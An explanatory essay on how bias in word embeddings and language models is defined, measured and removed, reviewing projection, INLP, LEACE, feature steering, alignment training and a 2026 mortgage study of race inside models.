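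Accuracy and equal treatment can also conflict. Turkish uses the same pronoun for men and women, so a program translating a sentence about a nurse into English may have to guess between "he" and "she". As long as most nurses are women, it will be right most often if it always writes "she", but it will then be wrong about every male nurse and right about every female one. No rule for guessing can get the most pronouns right and also treat both sexes alike.

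### Three cases

The tests give different answers about three of the associations in this dispute.

| Test | Nurses with women | Left hand with bad | Mental illness with temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | True as a statistic, false as a claim about women's nature | False, but almost nobody believes it | Depends on the illness |
| Harm | Harmful in hiring, useful to a historian | Very little today | Depends on how it affects patients |
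| Social decision | A prejudice where people want the jobs to be more evenly shared | No real regularity to change | No clear decision |
| Standard | Depends on whether the standard is accuracy or equal treatment | Departs from accuracy | Depends on the medical facts |

Bryson's example of the left hand fits her own hypothesis awkwardly. She attributes the association of left with bad to European cultural history, since the Romans believed that the left side was bad. But left hands aren't worse, so there is no regularity for a society to change. The error test also fits poorly, because it concerns beliefs and hardly anyone believes that left hands are worse. If developers chose what to edit by inaccuracy alone, this association would rank near the top, ahead of the one about nurses. Yet it now does left-handed people very little harm, although schools once forced many of them to write with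 their right hands.

Mental illness is a harder case. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues asked whether its stigma is a prejudice, citing an earlier finding that people stigmatize mental illness more than physical illness. But the test published in 2017 measured only whether words for illness were closer to "temporary" words or "permanent" ones. Its words for mental illness were mostly moods, such as "sad", "gloomy" and "tearful", while the physical list included "cancer". Sadness usually does pass, so the association between mental illness and "temporary" is partly accurate. The idea that depression is a passing mood might still harm someone with chronic depression, though it might comfort someone in a first episode. Psychiatrists can say how long depression tends to last, and patients can say how the assumption harms them, but neither can be learned from the cosine similarities between word vectors.

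### Whether accuracy settles the matter

Bryson recalls someone telling her, "You realise you just proved prejudices are true." She replied that the research had only shown that some biases reflect parts of historical reality. But the remark has a serious argument behind it. If an association matches the facts, removing it makes a system less accurate, and calling it a prejudice doesn't make it false. The psychologist Lee Jussim has long argued that many stereotypes match real group differences fairly well and that researchers were too quick to assume otherwise.

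Ignoring statistics about groups can lead to mistakes. *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization*, an article from the Prindle Institute, mentions a well-known example by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Steve is shy, helpful and tidy, and people tend to guess that he is a librarian rather than a farmer. Suppose there are 20 farmers for every librarian, and that the description fits 40% of librarians but only 10% of farmers. Then five farmers fit it for every librarian who does, so the chance that Steve is a librarian is one in six. The example supports using statistics but not stereotypes, because people go wrong by trusting their picture of a librarian and forgetting how few librarians there are.

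In 2011 the philosopher Tamar Gendler argued that to avoid bias in a society divided by race, people must either ignore some true information about groups or work to keep it from affecting them. Her main example is the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black. At his Washington club, a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Few members were Black and many of the staff were, so the statistics supported her assumption that he worked there. But the staff wore uniforms and Franklin did not. She relied on weak evidence about a group and overlooked better evidence about him, so she made a mistake even if accuracy is all that matters.

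In *Beyond accuracy*, Munton (2019) argues that an accurate statistic can itself be faulty, because a correct statistic can't always be projected, meaning extended to cases nobody has observed. People who believe a statistic also make assumptions about when it would hold, and those assumptions can be wrong even if the number is right. Suppose 90% of the programmers in a town are men. This is a reasonable basis for guessing the sex of a programmer there, but not for predicting who would become a programmer if the local school started teaching girls to code.

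Munton says the fault affects statistics on any subject, not just sensitive ones, and word embeddings seem especially prone to it. The GloVe vectors closely tracked the share of women in American occupations in 2015, but they include no record of the country or year. A developer who uses them in another country, or ten years later, is projecting the statistic without knowing whether it holds there or then.

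The philosopher Rima Basu goes further and argues that a belief can wrong someone even if it is true and well supported. If a waiter expects a bad tip because of a diner's race, the diner has a complaint even if the tip turns out to be small. Some philosophers defend the related view that a belief needs more evidence when it could wrong someone. According to McKenna, Begby replies that a person could have enough evidence to meet even a very strict requirement and might still wrong someone by acting on the belief.

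Basu's argument is persuasive about people, who care what others think of them, but less persuasive about embeddings, because similarity between two vectors doesn't insult anybody. The objection to an accurate association in software therefore has to rest on how the software uses it. An accurate statistic may be irrelevant to a decision. Most nurses are women, but that is no evidence about whether a particular man would make a good nurse, so a hiring program that marks him down because of it makes an error. An association's accuracy is therefore a much stronger reason not to call it false than to let it influence a decision.

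### What researchers have meant by "bias"

Researchers who measure and remove bias have rarely said which of these tests they are using. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that even those with clear aims often failed to explain which behavior was harmful, in what way, to whom and why. About 16% gave only vague reasons for the research or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical motive, often focusing on system performance instead.

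Researchers also used the term "racial bias" for different problems. They applied it both to embeddings that place African American names near unpleasant words and to filters that rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. The embeddings affect how a system treats text about Black people, while the filters affect Black people's own writing. A developer could fix one problem without improving the other.

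Blodgett and colleagues distinguish allocational harms, in which a system distributes jobs or loans unfairly, from representational harms, in which it demeans or ignores a group. Thirty of the papers mentioned allocational harms as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Blodgett and colleagues quote Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper as an example of work justified by later effects on products. They would rather researchers treated stereotyping as a harm in its own right. An engineer could then defend an edit to "nurse" without showing that it changed anyone's chances of getting a job, but would still have to explain whom the stereotype harms and how.

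Few later researchers appear to have followed this advice. *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) found definitions of bias or related terms in only 2 of 15 papers. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers published over about ten years and found that 155 had no working definition. Of these, 61 gave examples instead, and the other 94 relied on a mathematical measure. Only three papers explicitly referred to Blodgett and colleagues' work when defining bias.

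*On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) reports better results for 20 papers published in 2025, of which 15 defined bias concretely. But only 9 gave a clear ethical reason for their choice, and 12 described the people directly affected vaguely or not at all. Bhandari's review was a small course project, and Ghosh and Wilson's sample includes papers from before 2020, so the surveys can't establish a trend. They do suggest that researchers find it easier to define a bias than to explain why it is wrong.

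Without a stated reason for calling an association a prejudice, researchers may study whichever associations are convenient. Ghosh and Wilson found that 151 of the 189 papers studied gender, and some of the researchers said they chose it because labeled data were easy to find. Very few studied caste or stuttering. Being easier to measure doesn't make gender more important than caste under any of the four tests.

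### Choosing a judge

Even the measurements depend on human choices. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) tested the Google News word vectors with the ten word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used to find the gender direction. On one measure, "surgeon" leaned male when they used "she" and "he", but female when they used "woman" and "man". On another, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female. With either measure, only about a quarter of 320 occupations leaned the same way for all ten pairs. Averaging over several pairs should give steadier results, but the scores still wouldn't show when a bias becomes objectionable, a problem the researchers also mention.

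So an engineer can't find the prejudices in a model by examining its data alone, and each test requires a different judge. Under the error test, the judge is someone who knows the facts, such as a labor statistician or a doctor. The natural edit would reduce an exaggerated association to its real level and leave an accurate one alone. Under the harm test, the judges are people who know how a system affects others, including the people affected. Because these judges need to know the task, the harm test favors temporary edits for a single kind of decision over a permanent change to the model.

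If prejudice depends on what a society has decided, then a legislature or the public decides what counts, and developers would need different edits for each country and would have to update them as opinions change. If it depends on a standard, someone has to specify what the product is for, because a labor economist and a hiring manager could reasonably want opposite edits to the same vector for "nurse".

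## Whether editing representations removes prejudice or hides it

To neutralize "nurse", an engineer needs to measure how strongly the word is associated with women. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the word's position along the gender direction, then set that position to zero. This edit guarantees a perfect score on the measure, so the score can't show whether the stereotype is gone or remains in a form the measure doesn't detect.

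In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two debiased word embeddings for remaining gender bias. The first was Bolukbasi and colleagues' edited version of word2vec. For the second, GN-GloVe, Zhao and colleagues trained new vectors that concentrate gender information in the last number, so that users can remove that number.

For each embedding, Gonen and Goldberg excluded words gendered by definition, then took the 500 words that had leaned most toward "she" before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most toward "he". A standard algorithm sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters without using any information about gender. In a second test, they trained a classifier to predict the original leanings of 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested it on 4,000 others, where random guessing would be right half the time.

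| Test | word2vec | Edited word2vec | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier guesses the original leaning | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

So the debiased vectors still revealed most of what the debiasing was supposed to remove.

### Why "nurse" stays near "receptionist"

In the earlier invented example, "nurse" had only two numbers, and neutralizing it left (0, 1). Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but adding a third to the example is enough to show the problem. The first number still represents gender. The third is positive for words that often appear near "appointment" and negative for words that often appear near "engine". "She" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "he" is (−0.8, 0.6, 0).

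| Word | Original vector | After neutralizing | Cosine with "nurse" after neutralizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 1 |
| receptionist | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | (0, 0.73, 0.68) | 0.99 |
| mechanic | (−0.6, 0.64, −0.48) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 |
| captain | (−0.48, 0.64, −0.6) | (0, 0.73, −0.68) | 0.17 |

After neutralizing, all four words are equally close to "she" and "he". "Nurse", for example, has a cosine of 0.48 with both. But "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and far from "captain". A program can recover the original leaning of all four words by checking only whether the third number is positive.

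Gonen and Goldberg found the same pattern in the real vectors, where "nurse" stayed close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". For each occupation, they counted how many of its nearest neighbors had originally leaned male. In the unedited word2vec vectors, this count had a correlation of 0.747 with the occupation's own leaning. After the edit, the correlation was still 0.606.

Gonen and Goldberg worry most about proxies. If a company trains a program on past hiring decisions that favored men, the program can learn to prefer résumés with some male-leaning words and extend that preference to similar words, even if it never sees an applicant's sex. They didn't build such a program, but the 2016 edit widened the gap between men and women in Prost and colleagues' occupation classifier, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

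The clusters are weaker evidence of prejudice than of gender information. The words with the strongest original leanings included "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other. Any useful embedding will keep words about clothing and babies apart from words about sport. The experiments refute the claim that an edited embedding is gender-neutral, because they show that the edit didn't erase gender, but some of the similarities that survived may not be stereotypes.

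### What projection can guarantee

Four months later, *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proved that removing a gender direction can be equivalent to training on an unbiased collection of text, a result that seemed to support the opposite conclusion.

They rely on the fact that word2vec and GloVe both compress a large table of statistics about which words occur together. Each word has a word vector and a context vector, and the entry in the table for "door" and "male" is roughly the dot product of the word vector for "door" and the context vector for "male". Ethayarajh and colleagues count "door" as unbiased if its entries for "male" and "female" are equal, which means that

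door · (male context − female context) = 0

If the embedding reproduces the table perfectly, every context vector is the same multiple, λ, of the corresponding word vector. The left side then equals λ × door · (male − female). Projection makes this zero, so the edited vector for "door" is the one training would have produced if "door" had been equally associated with both words in the text.

The theorem has conditions that Bolukbasi and colleagues' method doesn't meet. They rescaled the vectors to length 1 before the edit, which discards information used in the proof. They also removed only the main direction among their ten word pairs, while the proof requires removing every direction the pairs span. A real embedding also doesn't reproduce its table without error. The theorem therefore supports an improved version of the 2016 method more than the version Gonen and Goldberg tested.

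The guarantee also covers only the chosen pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a word can be neutral between "man" and "woman" but not between "policeman" and "policewoman", and suggest this as a possible reason the clusters survive. The two papers hardly conflict, because "unbiased" in the theorem means balanced between particular words, and an embedding can meet that definition and still contain stereotypes. If a collection of text mentioned nurses with "he" and "she" equally often, nurses and receptionists could still appear in similar sentences, and an embedding trained on that text would put them close together.

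Even a sound projection depends on the list of words to protect from it. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the longer list produced by Bolukbasi and colleagues' classifier included "wolf cub" and "au lait" but not "godfather". With that list, the edit preserved only 16.5% of appropriate, strongly gendered analogies, such as king and queen, and 80% of the stereotyped ones. To choose which words to protect, Ethayarajh and colleagues instead compared each word's position along a gender direction with its position along a second direction, built from stereotyped pairs like doctor and midwife. With the same projection, this rule preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones, so much of the failure they measured came from protecting the wrong words.

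### A flaw in the association test

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that WEAT, the association test by Caliskan and colleagues that Gonen and Goldberg used as one of their checks, can overestimate bias. WEAT uses cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of the word vectors, and in these embeddings a word's length depends on how common it is. If one attribute word is more common than the other, an unbiased word can appear biased. Pairs like "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most collections of text, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be. The problem could therefore affect the results for ethnic names, which rely on those lists, more than the results for gender.

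Their other objection is that people can get the result they want by choosing which words to test. "Door" was significantly more male than "curtain" when they measured gender with "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they used "man" and "woman". With only one target word on each side, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in cosines.

This is a fair warning about tests with very short lists, but it barely weakens Caliskan and colleagues' original results. Two words can be split in only two ways, so a "significant" result for "door" and "curtain" means almost nothing. Caliskan and colleagues used longer lists, which they hadn't chosen themselves.

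Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a measure of association that doesn't divide by the length of the word's vector, which lets them compare an embedding with the text it was trained on. In word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, the average gender association of 68 stereotyped words was 0.253 in the text and 0.450 in the embedding. For "nurse", it rose from 0.190 to 1.047. The average increase was even larger for properly gendered words, such as "queen", while the average for 200 randomly chosen neutral words hardly changed. So the training procedure exaggerates legitimate gender associations as well as stereotyped ones, which supports reducing the stereotyped associations at least to their level in the text.

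### Removing every direction a classifier can find

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that learns which gender directions to remove instead of relying on one chosen by hand. The method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict a word's gender leaning from its vector. The classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. INLP removes the direction the classifier relies on, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than chance.

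Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of their method on GloVe vectors and repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. After ten rounds it was already down to 54.4%, while removing ten directions based on Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs left it at 80.7%, evidently because people can't list all the ways in which text reveals gender. The words also stopped clustering by gender, and male and female names no longer differed significantly in their associations with career and family.

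But a small neural network, which isn't limited to weighted sums, still predicted the leaning correctly 85% of the time. Oddly, the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so whether gender appeared to be gone depended on the classifier used to test for it. An occupation's neighbors still indicated its original leaning, with a correlation of 0.734, down from 0.852.

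INLP may not need so many rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs the other words less. INLP got better WEAT scores, but most of its effects came after linear classifiers had already failed, so the researchers doubt that the extra rounds removed subtler forms of bias.

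*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition for success. Linear classifiers can do no better than always giving the same answer, by the measures of error normally used to train them, if and only if every group has the same average vector. A linear classifier scores each biography with a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector, so the average score of the women's biographies equals the score of their average vector. If the women's and men's biographies have the same average vector, no choice of weights can give them different average scores.

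LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, and W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out whatever correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, the edit removes at most one direction, while INLP may remove hundreds.

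Both teams tested their methods on online biographies, using vectors from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They used the same task and measured the same gap as Prost and colleagues, but their average gives extra weight to large gaps.

| Method | Correct occupation, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 80.9%, 75.2% | 0.184, 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3%, 77.3% | 0.198, 0.084 |
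| LEACE, with the classifier retrained | 79.3%, 78.1% | 0.198, 0.158 |

Retraining undid most of the improvement, even though LEACE had met its theorem's guarantee. This is probably because LEACE equalizes the average representations of men and women over all the biographies together. Male and female nurses can still have different averages if differences in other occupations cancel theirs out, and an occupation classifier can use that difference. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem and trained each of INLP's classifiers on a single occupation. INLP's gap stayed low with a retrained classifier, but INLP also removed many more directions and lost more accuracy, so the comparison doesn't prove that training on single occupations was the reason.

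The online post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the biographies are too simple a test. The post is about a different method, but its objection could apply here too, because biographies are full of words like "she" and "his". A technique could do well by handling a few such obvious words and still miss subtler clues to gender.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

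Suppose that after an edit, one number in each woman's vector is either −2 or 2, and the same number in each man's is either −1 or 1. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way gives the number no weight. But a hand-picked threshold of 1.5 picks out half of the women and none of the men, and a program that squares the number can separate the two groups perfectly, because it gets 4 for every woman and 1 for every man. Language models are not linear, so a guarantee against linear classifiers doesn't by itself stop a model from using the gender information that remains.

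Rankings are another weak point, because a linear score can have the same average for two groups and still tend to place members of one above members of the other, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. If three women score 1, 1 and 1, and three men score 0, 0 and 3, both groups average 1, but a woman outranks a man in six of the nine pairings. Search engines and hiring programs produce rankings, so the kind of harm that Bolukbasi and colleagues feared could persist even when averages are equal.

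Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can hide an attribute from every possible program without damaging the representation, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, so that nobody could find and remove it but a program with the key could still read it.

Researchers are still working on the general problem, which *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described as largely open. In 2026, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, presented a method that works in small steps, so that an engineer can see how much usefulness the model loses at each one. It outperformed earlier methods, and less usefulness was lost in more capable models, whose representations keep different attributes better separated. *Principled Nonlinear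 Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee that covers nonlinear classifiers, provided that training makes the edited representation statistically independent of the attribute. If the two are independent, no program can recover the attribute from the representation. But independence is hard to reach with real data, and earlier attempts to train for it often left information that a new classifier could recover.

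If a classifier can still recover information after it has been edited out, that is a serious problem for privacy, where a single successful classifier defeats the purpose. In hiring, whether the program uses an applicant's sex matters more than whether some other program could work it out. Testing whether a program uses the information requires a different experiment from testing whether the information can be recovered.

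### Editing the models in use now

Karvonen and Marks tested whether models use their representations of race and gender by measuring whether a midpoint edit changed hiring decisions. Its success is more convincing because they found the directions for race and gender in short invented scenarios, then applied them to real résumés from information technology. In one test, the only clue to an applicant's race was a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, indicated Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory indicated White ones. The models favored the Howard and Morehouse graduates, and the edit largely removed the preference. The colleges also differ in prestige, but if that were the main cause, an edit aimed at race should not have worked so well.

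The four instructions that failed in Karvonen and Marks's tests ranged from a reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of principles for fair hiring. In one setting, asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The researchers also deleted all the language about diversity from Meta's description of its culture, in case it had caused the preference for Black and female applicants, but the preference stayed about the same. An employer could hardly have predicted these results from the wording of a prompt.

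This is the best evidence so far for changing representations instead of instructions. It shows that race stopped affecting one kind of decision, but the model may still represent race. The method requires access to a model's internal values, so Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open models, and companies that rent a commercial model depend on its developer to make the edit. The scenarios also lacked detailed job descriptions, and other details might bring a gap back.

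Attempts to edit bias itself, rather than an attribute like race, have had less predictable results. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an experiment on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The company had earlier identified millions of "features" in the model, which are directions in its internal numerical values that respond to recognizable topics. The new study strengthened or weakened each of 29 features related to social bias or politics while the model answered multiple-choice questions.

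Steering any of the 29 features by a factor between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's general knowledge, but outside that range its accuracy fell sharply. Within the range, strengthening a feature for multiple perspectives and balance reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, with larger reductions of 17% for age bias and 7% for disability bias. Strengthening either that feature or another for neutrality tended to lower the scores for all nine kinds of social bias in the test.

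Other features had surprising effects. Strengthening one that responds to discussions of gender bias, from −5 to 5, raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, though an engineer might expect it to make the model more careful. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic concludes that the text that activates a feature doesn't reliably predict the effect of steering it.

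These results are a reason not to edit a model based only on a feature's label. They aren't a reason to prefer instructions, though, because changing the prompt had comparable side effects in preliminary tests. Another limitation is the multiple-choice format, which isn't how people usually use a chatbot. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) includes a few open-ended answers. When asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unsteered model gave several endings, using both "she" and "he" for the nurse, a variety that a multiple-choice bias score doesn't capture.

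*CogBias* (2026) gives a possible reason why bias is hard to target. It tested how reliably a simple classifier could read four families of bias from the internal values of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The classifier was nearly perfect for errors of judgment and two other families, but less accurate and more erratic for social biases, which may make them harder to remove. Karvonen and Marks had an easier target, because it is clearer whether a résumé carries a man's or a woman's name than whether an answer is prejudiced.

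Whether an edit appears to have worked can also depend on the benchmark and the type of bias measured. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence. A score of 50 means no preference. On CrowS-Pairs, INLP improved BERT's gender score from 58.0 to 51.2 but worsened its race score from 58.1 to 68.0. With Llama 2, the gender score stayed at about 60 on CrowS-Pairs but improved from 70.6 to 64.0 on StereoSet, so a developer who ran only one of these tests could honestly report either success or failure.

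Later training could also undo a permanent edit. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) argue in *Robust Debias* that a bias edited out of a model's representations may return when the model is trained for a new task, since the new data may contain the same bias. They study only BERT and related models. Karvonen and Marks's edit avoids part of this problem because it runs each time the model makes a decision, though an engineer would have to check that the directions still work in the retrained model.

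### Training the behavior instead

Alignment training, the main alternative to editing, has the opposite weakness. It clearly changes what models write, but it can leave their output unchanged in cases the training didn't cover.

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, showed no bias on three standard benchmarks. The researchers also gave GPT-4 and other models a word test like the one Apsel and Jones later used. A model might have to divide words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen" between John and Sara (*Could you be wrong*, 2025). GPT-4 and most of the others produced stereotyped pairings, by race as well as gender, and these pairings correlated with discriminatory decisions.

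The benchmarks had therefore measured how models respond to open stereotypes, not whether stereotypes affect everything they produce. But the word task is limited too, because it asks for associations without any context in which a sensible person would refuse to pair Sara with "kitchen". Its results are informative because they correlate with decisions, but a company would still need to test the decisions it cares about. *Could you be wrong* adds that ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own pairings only after a user asked the question in the paper's title, though it then did so immediately.

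In Apsel and Jones's 2026 experiments, some newer models did better on this kind of test when they reasoned first. But the experiments included only models from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for models released in late 2026.

Sun and colleagues also found that alignment training reduced Llama 3's agreement with openly racist statements. But in the word-pairing task, the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give 50%. When the prompts used racial names, which made it clear that the task was about people, the trained models' figure was 38.5%.

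That last number matters as much as the rise to 91.4%, because it shows that alignment training can affect indirect tests, and may even overcorrect, as long as the model treats the question as one about race. The training failed when "black" could also mean a color. It didn't adequately cover such ambiguous cases, and more varied examples might fix this, as Sun and colleagues' retraining did in part.

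Dialect is a harder version of the same problem, because a text can reveal a writer's race without mentioning it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri et al., 2024) showed that language models have a covert racial prejudice against speakers of African American English. A rule against insulting Black people doesn't address this, since no one has mentioned them.

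Editing has a mixed record on dialect as well. In a 2020 experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues had a classifier judge whether tweets were happy or sad, and arranged the data so that 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in standard American English. INLP cut the gap between the two dialect groups from 0.45 to 0.15, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the data were balanced, the gap fell only from 0.19 to 0.16, and accuracy hardly changed.

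### Equal decisions with race still inside

A mortgage experiment from May 2026 brings the two remedies together. For *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model that had been through alignment training, approved 27.1% of the applications with typically Black names and 27.3% of those with typically White names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, and these favored each group about equally often.

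Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer and almost disappeared at the last one. To test whether this difference could influence a decision, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the model's internal values. In the middle layers, shifting approved applications with White names toward the average for Black names turned nearly all of the approvals into denials. Shifting denied applications in either direction produced hardly any approvals. Qwen2.5 14B also made equal decisions for the two groups and had a similar internal difference, but there the shift changed decisions mainly for applicants with Black names.

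The equal approval rates are a success for alignment training, even though a hidden difference remains inside the model. The model has to represent the applicant's name somehow. The difference was only about 1% of the size of the internal values, so multiplying it by 40 creates a very large disturbance that no ordinary application would cause. Tripathy and Buckmann ran a control with pairs of names from the same racial group, and far fewer decisions flipped. But the internal differences between those names were also much smaller, so the same multiplication disturbed the model less. The control supports their claim that race matters to the effect, but it doesn't show how much.

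Their tests with prompts are closer to real use. They had a second model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black applicants without mentioning race. With the most effective instruction, which was to look for "social credibility" in the whole application, including the name, Gemma approved 10% of applicants with Black names and 37.6% of those with White names. Another instruction mentioned professional pedigree but not names, and the rates were still 7.8% and 15.6%, respectively. A fourth search found almost no gap. The pedigree result is more worrying than the one from multiplying the signal, because a lender could write a similar instruction without meaning to discriminate.

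Tripathy and Buckmann also made the model consistently deny Black applicants by retraining fewer than 6,000 of its 12 billion parameters on 500 pairs of applications. This shows that someone can undo alignment training with little data and few changes to the model. But it isn't a reason to prefer editing, because a lender who wanted to discriminate could just as easily switch off an edit like Karvonen and Marks's.

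For a lender acting in good faith, the prompts matter most. The original mortgage applications were short and uniform, like the simple hiring prompts in which Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gap. An edit that removes race while the model reads an application might have blocked the effect of the pedigree instruction, but neither team tried this combination. Tripathy and Buckmann recommend that auditors examine a model's internal values as well as its decisions. Internal tests can help auditors decide where to look, but a trace of race inside a model that reads names isn't enough to condemn it. Auditors would also need to vary the instructions, as real lenders do, and check whether the decisions change.

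## What information is lost when associations are removed

A lender that hides race from its model deliberately removes information because an applicant's race shouldn't affect a loan, but a historian studying how banks treated Black borrowers would want that information. In 2016, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues made the general claim that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". A small calculation shows when this is true and how much information is lost.

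### The cost of a neutral pronoun

Suppose that 90% of the people a text calls nurses are women, and a language model has to predict the next pronoun for a nurse. Nothing else in the text reveals the nurse's sex. Information theory scores the prediction by the probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next:

cost in bits = log₂(1 / probability given to the correct word)

| Probability given to "she" | Cost if the word is "she" | Cost if the word is "he" | Average cost |
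|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.68 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 9.97 | 1.00 |

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. If 90% of the pronouns in some context are "she" and the rest are "he", a calibrated model gives "she" a probability of 90%. Its average log loss is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. An even guess between the two pronouns always has a loss of 1 bit, so neutrality adds an average of 0.53 bits per pronoun.

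The claim from 2016 is correct for a calibrated association, but not for an exaggerated one. Lowering a model's 99% to 90% reduces both the bias and the prediction error, the latter by 0.21 bits. At 99.9%, the model's predictions are as poor as they would be with no information about nurses. Such exaggeration occurs in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that word2vec made the gender association of "nurse" more than five times as strong as it was in the text.

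Removing an association also doesn't quite make a model neutral. If 60% of the people in the text are men, a model that has lost only the link between jobs and sex would give "she" a 40% probability for a nurse. Its average loss would be 1.26 bits, which is higher than with the even guess.

### What happens to the male nurse

A translator can't print a probability, so it needs a rule for choosing a pronoun.

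| Rule | Nurses called "she" | Correct overall | Correct for women | Correct for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the likelier pronoun | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Choose "she" at random 90% of the time | 90% | 82% | 90% | 10% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If 90% of nurses are women, a system that always refers to a nurse as "she" represents all nurses as women and is wrong about every man. The underlying model may be perfectly calibrated, in which case the exaggeration comes entirely from the rule for choosing pronouns. Choosing by coin toss would treat men and women equally, but it would assign the wrong pronoun to about half of each group.

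The same conflict appears when prediction error is measured in bits. Replacing a calibrated guess about a nurse's gender with an even one reduces the error by 2.32 bits for each male nurse and increases it by 0.85 bits for each female nurse. There are nine women for every man, so the average error rises. Average accuracy doesn't measure fairness to the individual, and an engineer who reports only the average has already decided how much errors about men should count.

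Whether an edit reduces bias depends on the standard of comparison. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2024) defines social bias as the distance between a system's associations and a chosen reference, which could be an even split, US labor statistics or the training data. For two groups, the measure adds up the differences between each group's share in the system's output and its share in the reference. Always writing "she" scores 1.0 against an even split but only 0.2 against the text in the example. The coin toss scores 0 against an even split and 0.8 against the text. An engineer who switched from one rule to the other could therefore truthfully report either a large fall in bias or a large rise, depending on the reference.

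### Which tasks need the association

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues noted in their draft that the link between jobs and sex should not be used in screening applicants but is essential for analyzing old job advertisements. In medicine, associations can also be useful in decisions about individuals, because a patient's sex or ancestry can be evidence about the patient's own health. A rule that allowed associations only in questions about groups would therefore suit the draft's two examples but not medicine. Wang and colleagues cite research by Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, who found that medical models that ignore race can be worse at correcting for racial disparities. Wang and colleagues' own tests contain no medical questions, so they don't show how often this problem arises with chatbots.

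Auditors also need these associations to detect discrimination. If a company's hiring records don't include applicants' race, an auditor may have to estimate it from their names, using the same link between names and race that the hiring program should ignore.

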